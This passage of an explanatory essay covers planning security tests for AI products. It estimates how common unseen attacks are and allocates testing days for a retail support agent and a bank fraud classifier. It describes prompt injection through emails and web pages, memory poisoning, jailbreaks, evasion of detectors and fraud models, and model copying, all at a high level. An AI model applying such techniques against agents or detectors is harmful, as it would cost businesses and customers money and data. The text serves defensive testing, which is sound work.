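Vets face a similar problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free from a disease without testing every animal. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe this as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The usual method assumes that the disease is present in some share of the animals, then calculates how likely it is that every test would still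 come back negative:

P(no cases found) = (1 − p × s)ⁿ

Here p is the share of animals with the disease, s is the chance that the test detects an infected animal, and n is the number of animals tested. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of finding no cases is 5%. A higher p would make that probability smaller.

For attacks, n is the number of inputs that analysts examined and s is the chance that they would recognise the attack. With 100 independent samples and perfect recognition, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. Basiri and Brunsdon (2022), in *Missing data as data*, give the convenient shortcut of 3/n. The bound rises quickly if analysts miss cases:

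| Chance that an analyst recognises the attack | Upper bound after zero cases in 100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 3% |
| 30% | About 10% |
| 10% | About 30% |
| Below 3% | No useful bound |

In the last row, even if every input in the sample were such an attack, there would be a more than 5% chance of recognising none of them. This probably applies to invisible gradient-based changes in the 100 phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied.

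The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. Criminals often make many phishing pages from one kit, so 100 pages may represent far fewer decisions about how to evade a detector. If the pages came from 20 kits and every page from a kit used the same method, the sample size would effectively be 20, and the bound would be about 14% of kits even with perfect recognition.

An upper bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers the same rule in drug safety, notes that it can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. If the bound is 3%, the true share of attacks could be zero, but a million inputs could also include 30,000 attacks.

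*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when a drug trial reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions are useful for threat reports. A vendor that reports seeing no optimised attacks should be able to say how it would have recognised one, how many inputs it examined and over what period.

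### Why the bound does not transfer

Even a sound bound applies only to the population sampled. If recognition were perfect and the pages were independent, the 3% bound would still describe only the phishing pages that one company's detector was uncertain about in one month. It would not cover pages the detector judged safe.

Other products differ in ways that affect what attackers do. Attackers could download Gmail's file-type model, but they usually can't see the model in a network intrusion detector. Getting past a bank's identity check might be worth thousands of dollars, whereas one phishing page among many may be worth very little. Another phishing detector might have a weakness that lets attackers evade it without even blurring a logo. We can therefore infer little about attacks on one product from attacks on a different one, and collecting more examples from the same product doesn't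 help.

Meletis and colleagues list three assumptions behind the simplest form of the method: the test is perfect, every animal is equally likely to have the disease, and every animal is equally likely to be tested. They say these assumptions usually don't hold. Vets can partly correct for this by dividing animals into groups with different risks and sampling each group. To do the same for AI products, researchers would need samples from many kinds of product and some idea of which ones attackers prefer.

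### How many campaigns could stay hidden

If each attack campaign independently has a 5% chance of becoming public, the probability that ten campaigns all stay hidden is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the chance is 50%, the probability is about 0.001.

| Chance that each campaign becomes public | Probability that ten all stay hidden | Campaigns needed before complete silence has less than a 5% chance |
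|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 59 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 5 |

If each campaign had a 5% chance of being exposed, it would not be surprising if there had been dozens and nobody had heard of one. If the chance were 50%, hearing of none would be good evidence that there were very few. Nobody knows the chance of exposure for optimised attacks on AI products, and it surely varies with the attack. Copying a commercial model takes millions of requests, so it is presumably much more likely to be exposed than altering a few insurance photographs.

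A single gap in detection may also hide all the campaigns. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no existing source can recognise a particular technique, and that if one can, each of the ten campaigns has an independent 50% chance of being exposed. The probability that all ten stay hidden is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001, or just over 0.50.

### "Nobody has noticed any"

This step holds only for a narrow class of attacks. The attacker Sophos found used an automated cycle of testing and improvement, although a person also reviewed the results. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report had agents rewrite malware until it passed. Artists have used gradients to poison image generators. The public record still contains no case of a criminal computing gradients to defeat a product's model.

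*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* also considers choosing each attempt by random search instead of gradients. In the study's gradient-based attack, trying more candidates at each step helped only up to a point, because the attack had already used the gradient to find the important places to change. Random search would therefore probably need more attempts. That is a serious obstacle if the product limits queries, but it matters little to an attacker who has a copy of the model.

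An investigator who found only the final file might not be able to tell which method produced it. A company concerned with the damage doesn't need to know, because the altered file would get past the detector either way. A lack of evidence about gradients is therefore a poor reason to ignore optimisation in general.

### Biases in the record

Security companies benefit from reporting new kinds of threat, so some of the attacks on record may not be real. In August 2025, the security company ESET reported PromptLock as the first ransomware powered by AI. Sophos notes that it later proved to be most likely an academic proof of concept. Sophos also writes that attackers probably use AI more than any vendor can prove. That is plausible, but Sophos sells protection and so benefits from the claim, and readers can't check it.

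This commercial bias partly supports the sceptic. A vendor that caught a criminal using a gradient-based attack on a customer's model would have a strong incentive to publish the case, and none seems to have done so. But the company whose model failed often has the best evidence, and it may prefer to fix the problem quietly.

It is easy to mistake victims who report nothing for people who were never attacked. Basiri and Brunsdon give the example of burglary figures based on insurance claims. Uninsured households appear to have no burglaries, and they are often poor and can't afford alarms either, so someone reading the figures could conclude that homes without alarms are safe. Similarly, when a company that doesn't monitor its AI products has no attacks on record, researchers surveying companies could wrongly conclude that monitoring is unnecessary.

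Companies may also stay silent to protect trade secrets, because a full report on an agent could reveal how it works. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where concern about intellectual property has contributed to under-reporting. They find a more hopeful example in European aviation, where some reports are compulsory and others voluntary, identifying details are removed, and people who report are protected from punishment. The EU's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems took effect in August 2026, but the other main requirements for those systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. It may be years before these reports provide much evidence about attacks.

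According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance in medicine advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs. The same caution applies to incident repositories, which hold the same kind of data.

Counting sessions instead of attackers creates another bias, because whoever sends the most traffic gets the most weight. Suppose one scanner sends 40,000 greetings to a server and one careful attacker sends a single malicious email. The second attacker is half of the attackers but accounts for only 0.0025% of the recorded events. Two addresses sent most of GreyNoise's sessions, so a chart of attack types by session would mainly show what those two addresses did. Attacks that produce little traffic would look negligible even if many people were using them.

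### Several silent sources

When several imperfect sources all find nothing, that is still some evidence of absence, and vets have a method for combining such evidence. *Combining information from surveys of several species* estimates the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a parasitic tapeworm between 2000 and 2009. It combines surveys of up to five animal populations into one measure of how likely the surveys were to find the parasite if it was present.

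If the sources are independent, the chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their separate chances of missing it. Take an invented example in which provider logs have a 60% chance of revealing a widespread technique, honeypots 30% and web crawls 20%:

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.22

Someone who began with a 50% belief that attackers were using the technique should lower it to about 18% after finding nothing in all three sources. If each source had only a 5% chance of revealing the technique, the chance of all three missing it would be 86%, and the belief would fall only to about 46%. Finding nothing in a source that could not reveal the technique doesn't change the belief, because it multiplies the chance of a miss by one.

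This reply is strongest for attacks that would be common and look strange. If thousands of criminals were pasting optimised strings of odd characters into chatbots, providers would probably have noticed, and some of the strings would probably have turned up on honeypots. On criminal forums, Sophos saw users selling access to commercial models, sharing jailbreaks and advertising voice bots for phone scams. It also mentions PolyEngine, a tool for disguising malware by changing its code. It does not describe any of these products as computing gradients, although a seller whose tool did so would have reason to advertise it. The lack of such reports makes a large criminal market for these tools less likely, but tells us little about whether attackers build them for private use.

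The sources are also less independent than they look. Several companies search for the same well-known phrases, describe the same incidents, and learn from each other's reports what an attack should look like. If they all overlook injections written in ordinary prose, the lack of such attacks in all their reports is only slightly stronger evidence that the attacks aren't happening than the lack of them in one company's reports.

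### "Companies need not plan for them"

Even if optimised attacks are rare, companies may still need to prepare for them. Pustozerova and colleagues argue for preparing because of how much damage such attacks could do. An attack with a 1% chance of happening in a year and a cost of $10 million has the same expected cost as one with a 50% chance and a cost of $200,000.

Rare attacks can also become common quickly. In Bilge and Dumitras's data, the volume of attacks on a flaw increased by up to 100,000 times after the flaw became public. The sceptic can reasonably answer that methods for computing gradient-based attacks have been public for more than ten years and nobody has reported a similar surge. But a change in defences can also move attackers to a different method, as it did with PINs, and AI companies are trying to block the simple methods that work today.

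Waiting can still be sensible. Böhme and Moore simulated a defender with a $1 million asset, 25 possible threats and a loss of $25,000 from each successful attack. With moderate uncertainty about which attack was cheapest, a defender who had to choose once bought 12 defences and suffered attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who could add protection later began with nine and suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but got a better return on security spending, 53% compared with 31%, by learning from experience where to spend.

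That result depends on the defender finding out which attack succeeded, surviving the loss and being able to fix the weakness afterwards. If defences require a large initial investment, then under the model it is better to buy somewhat more of them at the start. The model leaves out harm to anyone other than the defender. Waiting is therefore reasonable for a spam filter that loses a little accuracy and receives complaints the same day, but not for an agent that can move large sums of money or a detector whose failures nobody would recognise as attacks.

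## Using the evidence to choose what to test

A company should spend most of its testing time on attacks that adversaries have already used against similar products, and reserve some for attacks that could do serious harm without anyone noticing. How much to reserve depends on the product. The same evidence points mainly to keys, software and prompt injection for the shop's support agent, and mainly to evasion for a bank's fraud classifier.

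### A planning procedure

1. List the product's layers, and write down the failure that would matter in each. For the support agent's tools, it might be "a stranger's text causes a refund".
2. Collect the attacks that could cause each failure and grade the evidence for them, by asking who acted, how far they got, what the reporter captured and what the reporter sells.
3. Work out what access an attacker would have. This includes what they can submit, what they see of the result, and how many attempts they get before someone blocks them.
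4. Estimate the harm, and ask whether the company would notice the failure and could undo it.
5. Divide the time between attacks that are seen, demonstrated or only feasible, much like ATLAS's three maturity labels.

For step 5, an attack should count as "seen" only if adversaries have used it against a product with a similar purpose and similar exposure. Chinese companies copied Claude on a huge scale, but that doesn't mean anyone wants to copy a shop's support agent. Some weaknesses don't need a test. For example, if a leaked master key still works, the company should cancel it immediately.

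A rough way to compare tests is:

value per day = P(test finds a flaw) × yearly loss the fix would prevent / days needed

Suppose a three-day test has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that would cost $60,000 a year. The test is worth $10,000 a day. A ten-day test with a 10% chance of finding a $2 million flaw is worth $20,000 a day, although it will probably find nothing. These inputs will be guesses, but writing them down shows which guess the ranking depends on.

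EU rules on testing large financial companies, published on EUR-Lex, offer a precedent for dividing the time. They require at least three attack scenarios, and at most one can be a forward-looking scenario that current threat intelligence doesn't support. A company that runs three scenarios can therefore spend about a third of its effort on such an attack. The rules are not specific to AI, and no evidence shows that a third is the best share, but it is a sensible upper limit to start from.

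### Access in papers and in practice

Step 3 often changes the plan because many academic attacks need access that outsiders don't have. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems at work. About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could send inputs to their model and see its outputs, and 25.1% said outsiders had no access at all. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

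They also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that 11 black-box evasion attacks in the literature needed.

| Queries | Attacks needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | Not applicable | 15.6% |
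| No answer | Not applicable | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much access, because few products set their query limit at the number most of the attacks need. But products with no limit also allow that many queries. The rows above 1,000 add up to about 24% of respondents, who allow enough queries for ten of the 11 attacks. The typical attack in these papers is therefore impossible against many products but easy to attempt against a sizeable minority.

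The mismatch is larger for training-data poisoning. In 13 of 16 papers, researchers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could access their training data. Many respondents collected some of that data from the public internet, so an attacker might still reach it at its source. Almost half also adapted models somebody else had trained, which gives an attacker a way in without access to the company's own data.

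These percentages are a poor guide to the support agent. The survey dates from 2023, and the researchers did not send it to people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Respondents also described only the access they knew about, which leaves out stolen logins and misconfigured servers. A planner should ask the team that runs the product the same questions, then check the answers by trying to get in.

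### When a hardened model is worth its cost

If testers manage to evade a model, the company has to decide whether to harden it. It helps to work out which results would justify hardening before testing, because a test is less useful if no result would change the decision.

Raff and colleagues compare the average cost of errors per input for an ordinary model and a hardened one. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by hardening, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ.

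ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

hardened model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

In each line, the first term covers honest inputs and the second covers attacks. Every attack beats the ordinary model, while the hardened model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. Setting the two costs equal and cancelling the common terms gives:

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

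Hardening is worthwhile if it reduces accuracy by less than this. Raff and colleagues' simplified equation for unequal costs is missing a z, so it is safer to start from the two cost expressions. When both kinds of error cost the same, the denominator reduces to that single cost and z = Ap. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, this gives the 0.95-point limit stated near the start.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
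|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | The same | 0.95 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | The same | 0.0095 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 times | 0.94 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times | 8.6 points |

If one attack is 100 times rarer than another but does 100 times as much harm, defending against it justifies almost the same loss of accuracy. Developers therefore can't decide whether to harden a model based on an attack's rarity alone.

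The model makes several strong assumptions. It ignores the cost of hardening itself, although Raff and colleagues write that this can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. It assumes that attackers don't react, and that every ordinary error costs the same. The assumption that hardening works almost perfectly matters most. If a share s of attacks beats the ordinary model and a share r beats the hardened one, the limit becomes:

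z = cₐp(s − r) / (cₙ(1 − p))

Suppose testers beat the ordinary model in 30% of attempts and the hardened one in 20%. If 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss falls from 0.94 points to 0.10. Testing both models is the only way to get s and r for a particular product.

To estimate p, Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of the model's predictions. This gives an upper bound on p, but the bound may be too high to guide a decision. If auditors would recognise every attack but find none in 3,000 inputs, p could still be about 1 in 1,000. If attacks are 100 times as costly, the acceptable loss could then be anywhere from zero to 8.6 points.

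Raff and colleagues advise most companies against hardening their models, and suggest cheaper measures such as making users register or retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also expect hardening to become more worthwhile, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their ordinary security.

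### A plan for the support agent

Suppose the shop rents a commercial model through a gateway and has 20 days of testers' time. The agent can read orders, help articles and couriers' pages, send email, and issue refunds.

| What to test | Evidence | Access the attacker needs | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed gateway, stolen keys, missing spending limits | Seen, with harm | An internet connection or a leaked key | 4 |
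| Malicious packages and updates | Seen, with harm | Ability to publish software the shop installs | 3 |
| Instructions in emails, web pages and help articles | Attempts seen; harm in one provider's account | Ability to write something the agent reads | 6 |
| Customers persuading the agent to break its rules | Attempts seen | A customer account | 3 |
| False entries in the agent's memory | Attempts seen | A link or message that the user opens | 2 |
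| Automated search for prompts that work | Demonstrated | Many chats, or a similar model to practise on | 2 |
| Copying the model or inferring its training data | Seen only against model companies | Many queries | 0 |

Attacks through keys and packages have the best evidence of harm, but injected instructions get more testing time because they are harder to test. The shop can check its software versions and key permissions against a list, but no list covers all the ways a courier's page could mislead an agent. The known flaws are also spread across the product. Pustozerova and colleagues list examples in the data agents read, the context they work from and the tools they use.

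Testers should judge success by whether money moved or data left the system, not by what the agent wrote. They also need to repeat each attempt. If an injection works 4% of the time, ten attempts will all fail about two times in three, and testers need 74 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

One of the most useful tests bypasses the model. The EU rules let a company give testers who get stuck a "leg-up" so they can try the rest of the attack. For the support agent, testers could send commands straight to the refund and email tools, as if an injection had already succeeded. If the refund tool pays only to the original card and never more than the order's value, an attacker whose injection succeeds can't steal much through refunds, whether they wrote it by hand or used gradients to find it. This is a good reason to spend only two days on automated search.

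Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools and data sources while running, so the conditions behind an incident may never have arisen during testing. The shop therefore also needs to set firm limits on its tools and keep logs detailed enough to investigate failures.

### A plan for a fraud classifier

Now suppose a bank runs a model on its own servers to score card payments and transfers. A customer sees only whether a payment goes through. The model doesn't read free text, so prompt injection doesn't apply, but people are already being paid to make it give the wrong answer.

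Much payment fraud doesn't require an altered input. The EU's banking regulator, EBA (2025), reports that criminals increasingly target payments that are exempt from strict identity checks, or trick customers into approving payments. Customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, mainly because of such tricks. A scam payment that a customer makes from their usual phone may look normal to the model, so the bank should test whether anything else would stop it.

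Other fraudsters do look for weaknesses in the model. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. They write that fraudsters "poke" around for holes and that their orders tend to collect just below the point where an investigation would start. They illustrate this with a diagram and not with data, but they work on a system in daily use. Amazon's rule, in simplified form, is to accept an order if its estimated probability of fraud is below:

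1 − (vd − c) / (v(m + d) + f)

Here v is the order's value, m is the profit margin, d is the share of the value lost to fraud, c is the cost of an investigation, and f is the cost of annoying an honest customer. With invented values of 10% for m, 90% for d, $5 for c and $20 for f, the system would accept a $500 order with up to a 14% probability of fraud, and a $50 order with up to a 43% probability. A fraudster might therefore do better with ten small orders than with one large one. Testers can try this by hand, without knowledge of machine learning.

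*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether fraudsters could automate the search and explains why standard academic attacks suit card fraud badly. Every query is a real payment attempt, and a fraudster has a limited number of stolen cards and loses one when the bank blocks it. Fraudsters can choose the amount but usually can't see the card's payment history, which also affects the score. However, their changes to a payment don't have to be small, because human investigators see only the most suspicious payments. Lunghi and colleagues built a program that learns from each acceptance or refusal, and it was effective against two detection systems in tests on three datasets. This is laboratory evidence, so the attack counts only as feasible.

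Test results depend heavily on which fields the attacker can change. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) ran a gradient-based attack on neural networks trained on public financial data. The table gives the average number of successful attacks that were also valid records.

| How they ran the attack | Loan applications | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Change anything, then discard impossible records | 3.7 | 0 |
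| Correct impossible values after each step | 2,071 | 93.7 |
| Also change only fields the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

A tester who used only the method in the top row would have thought both models were nearly safe. Restricting the attacker to realistic fields stopped nearly every attack on the online-payment model, because that model relied mostly on information that a fraudster can't change. On the loan data, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the restriction, but with it all of the altered records were valid.

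This attack needs a model with usable gradients. Many fraud detectors combine hundreds of decision trees, which don't have usable gradients, so Zeng and colleagues tested those detectors with black-box search instead. Whether real attackers compute gradients hardly matters to a bank that uses this kind of detector.

The bank's 20 days might look like this:

| What to test | Evidence | Access the attacker needs | Days |
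|---|---|---|---|
| Tricked customers and exempt payments | Seen, with harm | Contact with a customer, or stolen card details | 5 |
| Manual probing with small, split or unusual payments | Seen, according to one operator | Some stolen cards | 5 |
| Automated search over fields the fraudster controls | Feasible | More stolen cards | 5 |
| Theft of the model or its settings | Ordinary intrusions seen | A staff login | 2 |
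| Malicious packages and model files | Seen, with harm | Ability to publish software the bank installs | 2 |
| False fraud reports that corrupt training data | Seen against Gmail, not banks | Many customer accounts | 1 |

To test the automated search, the bank could give testers 50 simulated cards, block each card after a refusal, and record how much money they obtain before the cards run out. The bank would spend little time on poisoning because, according to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough payments to affect training.

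The automated attack on the bank's classifier gets five days of testing and the one on the shop's agent gets two, although the evidence for the attack on the agent is better. This is because the shop can limit the damage with rules on the agent's tools, whereas the bank relies on the classifier's judgement for protection. A customer may later report the stolen money, but the payment record won't show whether the fraudster got lucky or used a program to search for weaknesses.

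In the break-even formula, the bank should also count false alarms and missed frauds separately and give each its own cost, as Butler and colleagues do, rather than use plain accuracy. Accuracy is misleading when fraud is rare. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that about 0.01% of card payments in Cyprus, or 1 in 10,000, were fraudulent in 2024. A model that approved every payment there would be about 99.99% accurate and catch no fraud. By value, the rate across Europe was 0.033% for cards and 0.001% for transfers, according to the ECB, the euro area's central bank. The fraud rate is also only a rough guide to p, since many fraudsters don't try to fool the model and the published figures probably leave out payments that banks blocked.

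### Common errors

- Ranking attacks by the number of recorded sessions. It is better to compare the number of separate attackers and the harm they did.
- Treating an ATLAS entry as proof that attackers have used the technique against a similar product.
- Testing only the techniques that ATLAS labels "Realized". Going by the July 2026 labels, the shop would skip indirect prompt injection, which gets more time than anything else in its plan.
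- Dropping every attack that nobody has seen. The bank would lose its test of automated search.
- Giving every unseen attack some time. Neither company can usefully search a downloaded model for an unknown trigger. They would do better to choose their supplier carefully and limit what the model's output can do.

### Observations that should change the plan

Both plans will become outdated. A company should review its plan after any of the following, without waiting for the next yearly assessment.

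| Observation | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| A victim or provider publishes a series of attempts in which each builds on the last result | Treat automated search as seen for that kind of product |
| Criminals start selling a tool that automates an attack | Assume that unskilled attackers can use it, and test with something similar |
| Someone steals or publishes the model, or the company puts it on customers' devices | Add white-box tests |
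| The agent gets a new tool, a memory or a higher refund limit | Repeat the injection tests before release |
| The company blocks a cheap attack that was common | Test the next cheapest attack, because attackers may switch to it |
| Accepted payments collect just below the investigation threshold | Move time to probing and automated search |
| A long period of good logs, which would have shown the attack, contains none | Reduce the time spent on that attack |
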